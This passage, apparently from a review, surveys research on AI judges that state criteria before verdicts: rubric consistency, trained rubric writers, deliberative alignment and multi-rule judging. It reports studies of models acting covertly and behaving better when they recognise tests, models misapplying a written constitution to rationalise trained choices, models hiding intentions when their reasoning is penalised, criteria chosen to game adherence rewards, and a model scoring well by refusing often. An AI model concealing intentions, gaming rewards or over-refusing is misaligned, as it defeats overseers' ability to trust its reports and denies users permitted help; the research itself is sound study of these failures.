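| Overall | +3.8 | +2.2 | −0.8 |

If the two conditions differ on a quarter of cases, an overall change of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. Only GPT-OSS-120B gained more than that, and nearly all of its gain came from chat. Chance can produce larger changes within a single subject, and the large swings on safety come from only about 80 pairs. Chat is the only subject where all three judges improved by more than a point. This may be because chat requests are less explicit about what a good response needs, while in coding and mathematics the main requirement is usually a correct answer.

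A real gain might not be due to the criteria. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the judge without a rubric gave its verdict with no written reasoning, so the judge with a rubric had both a list of standards and more text to work from. Separating these two effects would require a condition in which the judge is given filler text instead of criteria.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two kinds of criteria written before the verdict. Criteria drawn from the differences between the two responses substantially outperformed criteria written from the request alone. Writing criteria without seeing the responses may therefore have a drawback, because the model can't identify which standards would distinguish them.

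All of these studies concern judging, and none had a model write its criteria after the verdict or write filler of the same length before the verdict. The closest work tests whether a judge should write its critique before or after its verdict. The results were mixed, and the work varied the position of the reasons, not the criteria. Unless other studies have tested criteria written last and filler written first, we don't know how much of any benefit comes from the criteria themselves.

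### How steadily models apply their own criteria

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, used a procedure called GER-Eval to test how consistently models apply criteria they have written themselves. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B) scored texts from four datasets: USR (casual dialogue), HelpSteer2 (replies to instructions), SummEval (news summaries) and SumPubMed (summaries of biomedical papers).

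Each model wrote about five to eight criteria for a dataset, with a definition and a scoring scale for each. It then scored the texts one criterion at a time. It did this once with the criteria alone and once with some sample texts and scores added to the prompt. Siro and colleagues measured how often the two scores were identical and how closely they correlated, then did the same with the human criteria that came with each dataset. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

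| Dataset | Own criteria: identical scores | Own criteria: correlation | Human criteria: identical scores | Human criteria: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 76% | 0.68 | 85% | 0.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 75% | 0.78 | 78% | 0.81 |
| SummEval | 63% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.71 |
| SumPubMed | 64% | 0.56 | 60% | 0.58 |

Siro and colleagues write that models using their own criteria typically agreed with themselves 70–90% of the time, with correlations above 0.8 for most configurations. In their table, however, only 10 of the 20 agreement figures fall in that range and 9 fall below it, while only 8 of the 20 correlations exceed 0.8. They also conclude that models interpret their own criteria more effectively than human ones, but on this measure the two kinds are about equally stable overall, and the human criteria are clearly more stable for dialogue.

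The figures measure how stable the scores are when the prompt changes, which is one aspect of repeatability. They don't measure adherence to a decision rule, because the models scored each criterion and gave no overall verdict. Scores can also be stable simply because a model gives most texts the same mark. GPT-4o's scores stayed the same for 92% of the biomedical summaries, but the correlation was only 0.53, as one would expect if it were marking that way.

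The experiment also cannot show whether writing criteria makes a model's scores more repeatable, because the models never scored the texts without criteria. Each model used the same list in both rounds of scoring, so the figures exclude any variation that would come from writing a new list.

GER-Eval is also the closest test of having models apply another model's criteria. GPT-4o and Llama each supplied a list of criteria, which the other models applied. Siro and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to measure how well those models agreed. It is 1 when all the judges give the same scores and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. With Llama's list, it was between 0.73 and 0.81 on every dialogue criterion. With GPT-4o's list, it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On the biomedical summaries, it never exceeded 0.2 with either list.

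They take this as a sign that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", and that models apply other models' criteria least consistently of all. But the test with a model's own criteria compared the model with itself, while the test with borrowed criteria compared it with other models. Different models would probably agree with each other less than one model agrees with itself, whoever wrote the list. A fair test would have a model score the texts twice with its own list and twice with a borrowed one.

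### Agreement between judges

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that much of the agreement between judge models comes from shared habits, such as rewarding fluent, well-formatted text, so agreement alone doesn't show that a verdict is right. The study had three judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, score the responses of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. It repeated this at 11 temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is), for 105,600 evaluations in all.

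The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores on individual texts had an average correlation of 0.72. Judges can agree on which model is better overall and still disagree about a particular text, just as averaged rankings hid GPT-4o-mini's departures from its own criterion scores. A foundation choosing between two proposals depends on agreement about individual texts.

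They also found that judges agreed less about the output of better models. They attribute this to the judges relying on surface features that can't separate good texts from one another. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because when a model's texts are all about equally good, errors of the same size lower the correlation more.

#### Criteria written from expert knowledge

Song and colleagues then introduced MERG, a procedure that resembles pre-commitment prompting. The judge model first writes out background on the task, such as genre conventions and common mistakes. It then lists biases that might affect its scoring and turns this material into a rubric before scoring the text. For a Gothic horror story, the standard checklist covered suspense, coherence, style and grammar, while the MERG rubric included "Atmospheric Dread Construction" and "Restraint in Revelation".

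Compared with the standard method, the procedure lowered the correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's output and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. Song and colleagues infer that the agreement under the standard method was shallow. But the judges all used the same checklist under that method, and each could write its own under the new one, so they may have been scoring different things.

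A further experiment supports this simpler explanation. When each judge wrote its rubric independently, the average correlation was about 0.24. When the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own scoring criteria, it rose to about 0.62. Having one judge write the whole rubric for the others made little further difference. The claim that shared structure "restores 62% of total agreement" refers to this rise of 0.38, which is 62% of 0.62, not to the share of texts on which the judges agreed.

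A single model that writes new criteria for every run could give inconsistent answers for the same reason, though its lists would probably vary less than those of three different models. Fixing the headings and letting the model fill in the details would be an easy precaution.

With the new rubrics, agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, where professional standards exist, and fell by 0.06 in literature. Song and colleagues see this as evidence that expert knowledge increases agreement among judges where experts themselves agree. The explanation is plausible, but each of these figures is based on 12 to 19 tasks, and they are hard to reconcile with the average fall of 0.18 at the same temperature.

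Judges can agree less even when their judgement improves. One task was to write a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company after 2021, when a new policy banned for-profit school tutoring. Using the standard checklist, Claude scored one response 9.3 and Gemini scored it 9.9, and both praised its professional presentation. After the judges wrote down what they knew about the subject, Claude gave it 6.5, citing the policy, and GPT gave it 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges now disagreed, but two of them had noticed a fatal flaw. However, the study had no human labels, so it can't show how often the new rubrics led to better scores.

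### Agreement with people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, did have human labels and fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting any results. They asked whether clearer criteria make judges agree more with each other, and whether clearer criteria also bring judges closer to people. Their five judges included current models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

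An editor model first split each benchmark's human-written rubric into separate clauses. The judges applied these to a sample of texts, and the editor rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Because any rewriting might raise agreement, for instance by adding examples, the editor also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, as a control.

Agreement between judges was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to about 0.65. That was 0.074 more than rewriting the random clauses achieved. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (difference in rank correlation −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

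On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance. On all three benchmarks, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting randomly chosen ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

Judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts. Suppose three judge models disagree about whether a proposal is "value for money", and an editor redefines the phrase as the cost per person helped. The judges will now agree more often. But if experienced reviewers use the phrase to mean that a smaller budget couldn't produce the same result, the judges are applying the wrong standard. They might have disagreed originally because the phrase was open to both readings, and the editor had no way of knowing which one the reviewers intended.

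Clearer criteria also had no consistent effect on repeatability. Over repeated runs on the news summaries, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contradicted themselves less after the edits, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 contradicted themselves more. A person wrote the original criteria in every case, so this is only indirect evidence about criteria that a model writes itself. Still, the models are recent, and the results give no reason to assume that a more precise list makes every model more consistent.

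#### Judges that repeat their mistakes

A model used as a judge can give nearly the same scores each time and still match people's judgments poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses three times each from 0 to 100, using the same rubric of correctness, relevance, clarity and similar qualities. Nine people scored the same responses.

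| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus the human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The human scores were a stable reference, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of scorers. LLaMA-3-8B therefore consistently overrated the responses by a wide margin.

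These figures probably exaggerate the problem for stronger judges. Both judges are small by current standards, and the responses came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, so many were presumably poor in ways that judges seldom encounter now. But GER-Eval found the same gap with larger models. When GPT-4o-mini scored news summaries using human criteria, its two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, but neither correlated above 0.28 with human scores.

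The wording of a criterion may contribute to this kind of stability. Bagaria and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict judges' scores from the rubric text alone, and these did better than a trivial guess. Some of this predictability is harmless, because responses meet demanding criteria less often than easy ones. But to the extent that a judge's verdicts depend on the wording itself, they will repeat from run to run whatever response it is judging. Applying a list of criteria to deliberately mismatched responses would show how much of a judge's stability comes from the wording.

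### Rewriting and splitting a good rubric

If models write weak criteria from nothing, they might do better by improving a rubric that experts have already written. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using such a rubric:

- In the single-rubric method, the judge receives the expert rubric as it stands and gives a score in one call.
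- In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed and structured.
- In the list-of-items method, the judge marks each item in the rubric in a separate call, and a program adds up the marks.
- In criteria decomposition, a model breaks a general rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program fits weights to them using artificial examples.
- In prompt optimisation, a program called DSPy searches for the wording that produces the smallest error on artificial examples.

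The five judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all much less capable than current models. The benchmarks were school essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers to specialist biology questions (BioTAQ), and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows the average distance between the five judges' scores and the expert score, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

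| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 12.9 | 13.5 | – | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| HarmBench | 11.9 | 45.4 | – | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| BioTAQ | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | – | 21.5 |
| TwistDNA | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | – | 19.0 |

The unaltered rubric gave the best results on three of the four benchmarks. On BioTAQ, where some questions had up to 22 items to check, marking items separately helped Claude 3.5 Haiku a great deal and the two mini models somewhat. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole rubric at once.

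Some of the worst results seem to come from faults in particular prompts. With the rewritten HarmBench rubric, four of the five judges had nearly the same error, about 43.7%. With the optimised TwistDNA prompt, four had an error of 18.8%. Different models seldom make identical mistakes, so these prompts may have led them to give nearly every response the same score. In the other results, rewriting the rubric usually made little difference or increased the error.

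Splitting up an existing list of criteria seems safer than having a model create one. This may explain why decomposition failed even though Pan, Lin and colleagues found that judges do better when they check one requirement at a time. Their judges checked requirements that were already written as separate items, as in RAND's list-of-items method. In decomposition, a model had to invent sub-criteria for a general rubric, and the weights depended on artificial examples.

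Dev and colleagues emphasise that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this figure measures the benefit of using a better model. It compares the best judge with weaker ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano, that also used a single rubric. Every method in the study started from an expert rubric, so the study can't show how any of them compares with having no criteria.

### Listing reasons before a choice

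Outside judging, an early example of this kind of effect comes from research on patience. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could stand in for people in surveys. The models chose between 1,000 tokens (an invented currency) in one month and a larger reward later. The later reward was

$$r_2 = 1000\,(1 + i)^{d/12}$$

where $i$ is the yearly interest rate and $d$ the extra wait in months. At a rate of 50%, for example, the model could have 1,000 tokens in one month or 1,500 in thirteen. Someone who takes the 1,000 is treating a year's delay as costing more than 50%. By varying the rate from 5% to 200%, Goli and Singh could estimate how impatient each model was.

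GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much less patient than people when the prompt restricted their answers to "(1)" or "(2)". GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the size of the later reward. Goli and Singh then told GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision. They also edited the conversation so that GPT-4 appeared to have agreed to explain before choosing. GPT-4 then usually listed considerations, such as uncertainty and what it could do with the money in the meantime, before it answered. It was more patient than before, but still less patient than people.

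Writing down what matters can therefore change a choice as well as a score. However, the experiment doesn't test pre-commitment prompting, because the prompt asked for reasoning rather than criteria, and GPT-4 had access to the rewards while it reasoned. Its reasons also depended on the case, since risk came up more often in its reasoning when the delay was longer. The experiment had no filler condition, so the extra text might have changed the choices regardless of its content.

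It is also unclear whether the new choices were more accurate. Goli and Singh measured them against human patience because they wanted to imitate human respondents. That would be an odd standard for most decisions. For example, an employee seeking advice on investing the foundation's money would not want the model to copy the average person's impatience. The two models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but someone could easily adapt it by asking a current model what should determine such a choice before showing it any amounts or dates.

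### The cost in calls and tokens

Asking for criteria requires at least one extra call or a longer reply, but applying them usually adds more computation. In GER-Eval, a model scored each text on one criterion at a time, so a list of six criteria required six calls per text. The learned rubric bank of Sun and colleagues also needs six judgements per pair, while a direct comparison needs one.

Criteria that don't depend on the candidates can be reused, which saves tokens. Song and colleagues estimate that MERG takes three to four times as many tokens as the standard method, but only about 1.3 times as many once the rubric for a task is stored. If a foundation received ten applications to the same call for proposals and reused the rubric, it would average about 1.5 times as many tokens per application as the standard method. If it asked for new criteria with each application, it would use three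 to four times as many.

The absolute cost can be small. Han and Kim collected 129,770 judgements in a day for $236.69 at discounted batch prices, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Dev and colleagues estimate that grading with GPT-4.1 costs less than a thousandth of what they paid non-expert human graders, and it was at least as accurate in a small pilot. Cost was more of a constraint in 2023. Goli and Singh collected only ten answers per condition when GPT-4's answers included explanations, because the explanations made each answer much longer. They still collected 13,860 answers across 63 conditions in 22 languages.

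For the price of one MERG evaluation without a stored rubric, the employee could instead ask the plain question three times and take the majority answer, or ask a stronger model once. If either were as accurate, she would have little reason to ask for criteria for the sake of accuracy, although she might still want them to check the answer and explain it to a rejected applicant.

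## Training models to state criteria and apply them

A user can prompt a model to state its criteria and then follow them, but training can also reward the model for doing so. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With enough past grant decisions, the foundation could train a model this way, having it write criteria and a recommendation for each application. What the model learned would depend on whether the foundation rewarded correct recommendations, good criteria, or recommendations that matched the criteria.

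### Rewarding the verdict

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rewarded only the verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, call the method self-principled critique tuning. It trains a reward model that reads a request and one or more responses, writes principles for judging them, critiques each response and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The training runs as follows:

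1. For each case, the untrained model makes several attempts at writing principles, critiques and scores. A program discards the attempts in which the response labelled best didn't get the highest score. It also drops cases that the model got right every time, because they are too easy to teach it anything.
2. The model seldom succeeds on some hard cases, so the program can also tell it which response is best and let it try once more. Attempts that still get the answer wrong are thrown out.
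3. Fine-tuning on the surviving attempts teaches the model the format and the sequence.
4. Reinforcement learning begins. The model makes new attempts at each case, and each attempt earns 1 or −1.
5. An algorithm called GRPO compares the attempts at the same case and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier model keeps the format intact.

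If $S_i$ is the score the model gives response $i$, and $b$ is the response labelled best, the reward in step 4 is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_b > S_i \text{ for every other response } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula doesn't include the principles, so a model that writes sensible principles, ignores them and picks the winner some other way still earns the full reward whenever its pick is right. The training therefore encourages the model to follow its principles only to the extent that doing so makes its verdicts more accurate. The principles also aren't candidate-blind, since the model writes them with the responses in view. Step 2 even gives the model the answer before it writes its reasons. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes cut its critique short in these hinted attempts, especially on reasoning tasks, and saw this as a reason for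 the reinforcement learning stage.

They had first checked whether principles help an untrained judge. The table gives accuracy on difficult conversations (Chat Hard) and on requests with explicit instructions (IFEval).

| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
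| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The judges gained nothing from their own principles, except for Gemma on Chat Hard. GPT-4o generated the filtered principles, and the researchers kept only those whose accompanying scores matched the correct answer. GPT-4o had seen the responses, and the filter used the label for the same case, so some of the principles kept may simply have described the better response. The last column is therefore a generous estimate of how much principles help. Even so, GPT-4o gained less than two points from the filtered ones.

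After training, the model can judge a case several times, with the responses shuffled, and add up the scores. It writes new criteria on each run, so adding the scores averages out some of the variation this causes. Another small model can be trained to detect and exclude bad runs. Combining runs should make the verdict more repeatable, but the reader then has several lists of criteria instead of one to check the verdict against.

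Two other systems from 2025 are trained to follow a similar sequence. RM-R1 writes a rubric before judging a chat response, but for a reasoning problem it solves the problem itself first. EvalPlanner writes an evaluation plan, follows it and then gives a verdict. These models can be good judges. In one later comparison, a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 83.5% over three benchmarks, while DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model averaged 79.0%. But rewarding correct verdicts would also improve a judge that wrote no criteria, so we can't tell from these averages how much the criteria contributed. Measuring that requires training the same model on the same cases without the criteria stage.

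### Training the model that writes the criteria

Since a judge's own criteria are usually the weak part, as RubricBench suggested, several teams have trained the writer separately from the judge.

The comparison above comes from *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a pair of responses, one of which is known to be preferred. A large teacher model picks out the aspects of quality that matter for the request and assesses each response on them, quoting the text that supports its assessment. It then condenses the differences into a short rubric. A filter keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred response. Training Qwen3-8B on 3,000 such cases produced a rubric writer.

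| Average accuracy over three benchmarks | 8B models | 14B models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained rubric writer, untrained judge | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Trained rubric writer, trained judge | 87.0 | 88.3 |

Training the judge as well added only about a point, so an ordinary model can use these rubrics nearly as well as a specialised one. But the rubric writer sees both responses, so it may decide which is better first and then write criteria that favour it. The judge would then just repeat the writer's decision. The filter can't prevent this, because a rubric fitted to the winner passes it easily. This may work very well for picking winners, but for the foundation it would bring back the shifting criteria of the police chief experiment.

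Liu, Yan and colleagues also tested how much the length of a rubric matters. They randomly deleted a few criteria per case from an existing training set, in which most cases had at least seven, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy, about 95.7%, changed by at most 0.42 points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, but the result would be the same if the model had learned to predict the preferred response without relying much on the rubric.

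*GenRubric* trains a writer that sees only the request, so its criteria stay candidate-blind. Its reward needs no human labels. For each request the writer drafts eight rubrics, and a fixed model writes one response to satisfy each of them. The same fixed model then marks every response under every rubric. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of response $i$ under rubric $j$, $P_j$ is the highest score that rubric $j$ allows, and $m$ is the number of usable drafts, the main reward for rubric $i$ is

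$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

A rubric for grant proposals that covered only the budget would lead to a proposal with an excellent budget and little else, which would score badly under the other seven rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* gives some support for judging rubrics by the responses they lead to. It describes a case where comparing the texts of two rubrics favoured the one that led to the worse response.

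The test used 700 requests in medicine, law, finance and research, with responses from eight models. For each request, the researchers ranked the responses by the generated rubric and by an expert's rubric, and calculated the rank correlation.

| Rubric writer | Rank correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base model | 0.17 |
| After fine-tuning on existing rubrics | 0.32 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.45 |
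| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.43 |

After training, a small model slightly outperformed much larger ones, but a correlation of 0.45 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. When the test included only the three responses that the expert rubric ranked highest, the correlation fell to 0.21. The trained writer's rubrics were also about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, so some of its advantage may come from covering more requirements. The reward also doesn't penalize drafts for omitting a requirement if all eight omit it, and the RubricBench experiments suggested that repeated drafts from one model tend to share their omissions.

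*Rubricon* often appears alongside these systems, but it prompts an existing model to write rubrics instead of training one to do so. The model drafts five rubrics using a strong model's responses as examples, and *Rubricon* keeps the draft whose criteria best separate strong-model responses from weak-model ones. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. In the main tests, it scored different responses from those used to build the rubric. The approach assumes that a stronger model's answers are better, so a criterion that only detects the stronger model's style would look useful.

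The finished rubrics then supply the reward for training a model to answer questions. On HealthBench, a Qwen3.5-9B model trained with these rubrics performed 4.5% better than one trained with rubrics from the strongest alternative method.

### Training a model to recall a written policy

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced a method for teaching a model criteria that its developer wrote. A reasoning model answers sensitive requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and refers to the policy in its reasoning. A judge model, which also has the policy, selects the good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. In a reinforcement learning stage, the judge scores the model's answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning.

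OpenAI reported that its o1 models, trained this way, resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on both matters because a model can improve on either one alone by refusing more or less often.

Later results were more mixed. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research used the method to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert actions became much rarer but didn't disappear. The models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which by itself made them behave better, so the tests may overstate the improvement in ordinary use. Mittal's audit offers little support for the method either, since o4-mini, another model trained with it, scored highest largely because it refused most often.

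A model trained by deliberative alignment has to reproduce the policy from memory, whereas a prompted model has its list of criteria in the conversation. The trained model may recall the policy incompletely or recall the wrong part. But the developer can compare what it recalls with a fixed text, which doesn't exist when a model invents its own criteria.

### All the rules at once or one at a time

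Real policies contain dozens of rules, and a judge model may interpret a rule differently when it sees the others too. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Six judge models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, decided whether AI responses in 500 scenarios broke the rules.

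Each judge considered the full list in one call and each rule by itself in a separate call. It could answer yes (scored 1), unsure (½) or no (0). Breaking any rule breaks the list, so the verdict on the list, $Y_C$, should equal the most severe of the single-rule verdicts $Y_i$:

$$Y_C = \max_i Y_i$$

The two disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. The judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the whole list. In one scenario, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the response gave doses and suggested trying it. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it saw the full list. All six judges were also more lenient with the full list on a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing its own objectives.

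The disagreement rate for long lists somewhat exaggerates the problem. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of single-rule calls, and its errors were independent, 57 calls per scenario would produce at least one false violation in 44% of scenarios. Some rules also conflict, such as being thorough and being concise, and a response that balances them can seem to violate either one when that rule is checked alone. But random errors can't explain why judges found so many individual rules broken less often within the list. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift.

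When the judges gave a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict in the same reply, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the individual ones. The foundation's employee would therefore have found no error by recomputing the overall verdict, because the individual verdicts had already shifted. Only a separate call for each criterion would have revealed the shift.

Liao and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the conflict.

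Prompts that required a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

GRPO training rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full list of rules matched the most severe verdict that the original model had given on any single rule. Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model could have earned the reward by changing how it read individual rules, so the training included a penalty to discourage that. The penalty worked, as only 3.7% of the single-rule verdicts changed, compared with 36.4% of the full-list verdicts. The trained model also reasoned for longer, using about 2,200 tokens per verdict instead of 1,600.

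**Amending the rules.** RuleForge has two opposing roles. One looks for scenarios on which differently prompted judges disagree, and the other rewrites the rules to remove the ambiguity while staying close to their original intent. With the judge unchanged, 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent under the two best rewritten lists, and about 4% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both lists had gained rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

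Training produced the larger gain in consistency, but consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, and these scenarios have no agreed correct verdicts. Liao and colleagues trained the full-list verdicts to match the single-rule ones, and say they could equally have done the reverse. Their choice has some support, because Pan, Lin and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they checked requirements one at a time. An advantage of amending the rules is that people can read the result. They need to, because adding exceptions is an easy way to make verdicts agree, and an exception may weaken a rule that somebody meant to be absolute. Liao and colleagues recommend that a person check every amended list.

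A priority order doesn't help every judge, though. When Liao and colleagues restored OpenAI's own hierarchy to the original list, three judges became more consistent, two became less so and one didn't change significantly.

### When training conflicts with the criteria

In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the training and the rules favoured the same behaviour. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what happens when the training and the rules conflict. They trained Llama 3 8B on choices between a safe and a risky option, or between a reward now and a larger one later, and consistently rewarded one kind of choice. In another version, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, not on the model's reasoning.

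They then gave the model a written "constitution" that required the opposite behaviour. One model, trained to avoid risk, had instructions to pick the option with the highest potential payoff. It had to choose between a garden that might contain treasure and a bamboo grove where it was certain to find useful tools. It chose the grove, and argued that certainty was the highest potential reward. As training went on, the models followed their constitutions less, and a judge model rated their reasoning as less genuine.

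This failure is hard for a pre-commitment check to catch because the model keeps the same criterion throughout and cites it by name. But it misapplies the criterion to support the choice that training had rewarded. An employee who checked only for consistency would find the model's explanation consistent.

Part of the effect comes from the prompt. For the choices between options, it asked the model what it wanted to do and then how the principles supported that preference, which is close to asking for a rationalisation. When Howe and Carroll told the models to work through the principles without first stating a preference, the models complied more, but in most settings compliance still declined during training.

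The conflict was also more extreme than most real training would produce, since every training example rewarded behaviour that the later instructions forbade. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train a model this way, and leave open what would happen if only 5% of examples rewarded the forbidden behaviour. The experiment used one small model from 2024.

They also tested whether other models could spot the motivated reasoning. With an early version of the prompt, a small judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed 20% of it, and they had to use the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the rest. The final prompt made Flash-Lite flag too much reasoning as motivated. Early in training, for example, one model followed its constitution almost 60% of the time, but Flash-Lite rated only 45% of its reasoning as mostly genuine or better.

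In rare cases, the model's reasoning led the judge to accept a wrong answer. In one, the constitution required the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose a good sword immediately over a legendary one in a year, reasoning that it might not need a sword by then, and the judge accepted this as a reasonable reading of the principle. When shown the answer without the reasoning, the judge correctly marked it wrong.

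### Rewarding adherence directly

If training rewards a model whenever its verdict matches its stated criteria, a model that chooses its own criteria can earn the reward by choosing ones that are hard to violate.

Suppose the foundation's model follows its 50/30/20 rule 80% of the time. If it replaces the rule with "fund the proposal with more overall promise", any recommendation will match. The average reward for adherence is then 1 with the vague rule and 0.8 with the precise one, so training will favour the vague rule. Adding an equally weighted reward for accuracy reverses this only if the precise rule makes the recommendations more than 20 percentage points more accurate. No result in this literature suggests that a model's own criteria help that much on ordinary cases.

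The model can also keep the precise rule and learn to fit its marks to the verdict. The reward would then strengthen the behaviour that the check was supposed to expose. Liao and colleagues included a small reward for agreement between the overall verdict and the marks in the same reply, but their judges were already good at keeping the two consistent, and the rules were fixed in advance. The risk is greater when the model writes both the criteria and the marks.

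Researchers have proposed several defences, mostly for rubrics used to reward other models, which have the same weaknesses. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two of these weaknesses. One rubric omits an essential criterion, so a factual error is not penalised, and another is worded so loosely that a wrong response passes.

*Rewarding criteria that discriminate.* *GenRubric* adds a small reward for criteria that some responses pass and others fail. If a share $p$ of the responses pass a criterion, the reward is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is zero when every response passes and highest when half do. A criterion like "shows overall promise" would probably get no reward. But a model can game this reward too, because "mentions a date" gets the maximum if half the responses happen to mention one.

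Adding the two discrimination rewards raised the correlation with expert rubrics only slightly, from 0.438 to 0.443, and a penalty for redundant criteria brought it to 0.452. Tripling the weight on any of these terms made the result worse. The main reward may already give some protection against vague rubrics. A rubric that every response passes adds the same amount to all eight rewards, and the training compares each reward with the group average, so a vague rubric gains no advantage within the group. But if all eight drafts are vague, the training doesn't push the writer to improve.

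*Rubricon* has a model write deliberately poor responses that the current rubric may fail to catch. A separate reviewer lists their faults without seeing the rubric, and the faults become new criteria. *Rubricon* also removes any criterion that an evasive answer could satisfy. The full method, which includes other steps, produced rankings that agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best alternative. The foundation's employee could use the same idea without training a model, by asking for a bad proposal that would score well under her list.

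During *GenRubric*'s training, a fixed judge scores the responses, so the rubric writer can't skew the scores in its own favour. Liao and colleagues used the original model's verdicts as their target for the same reason. A fixed judge still makes errors, and a model under training may learn to exploit them.

In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the judge's performance recovered when it saw only the answer and not the reasoning. OpenAI's judge in deliberative alignment also doesn't see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. The foundation could similarly have a second model score the proposals under the stated criteria without seeing the first model's case for its recommendation.

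Penalising suspicious reasoning during training is riskier. Howe and Carroll cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models penalised for the content of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving. A detector is more useful for auditing a trained model if its output was never used as a reward.

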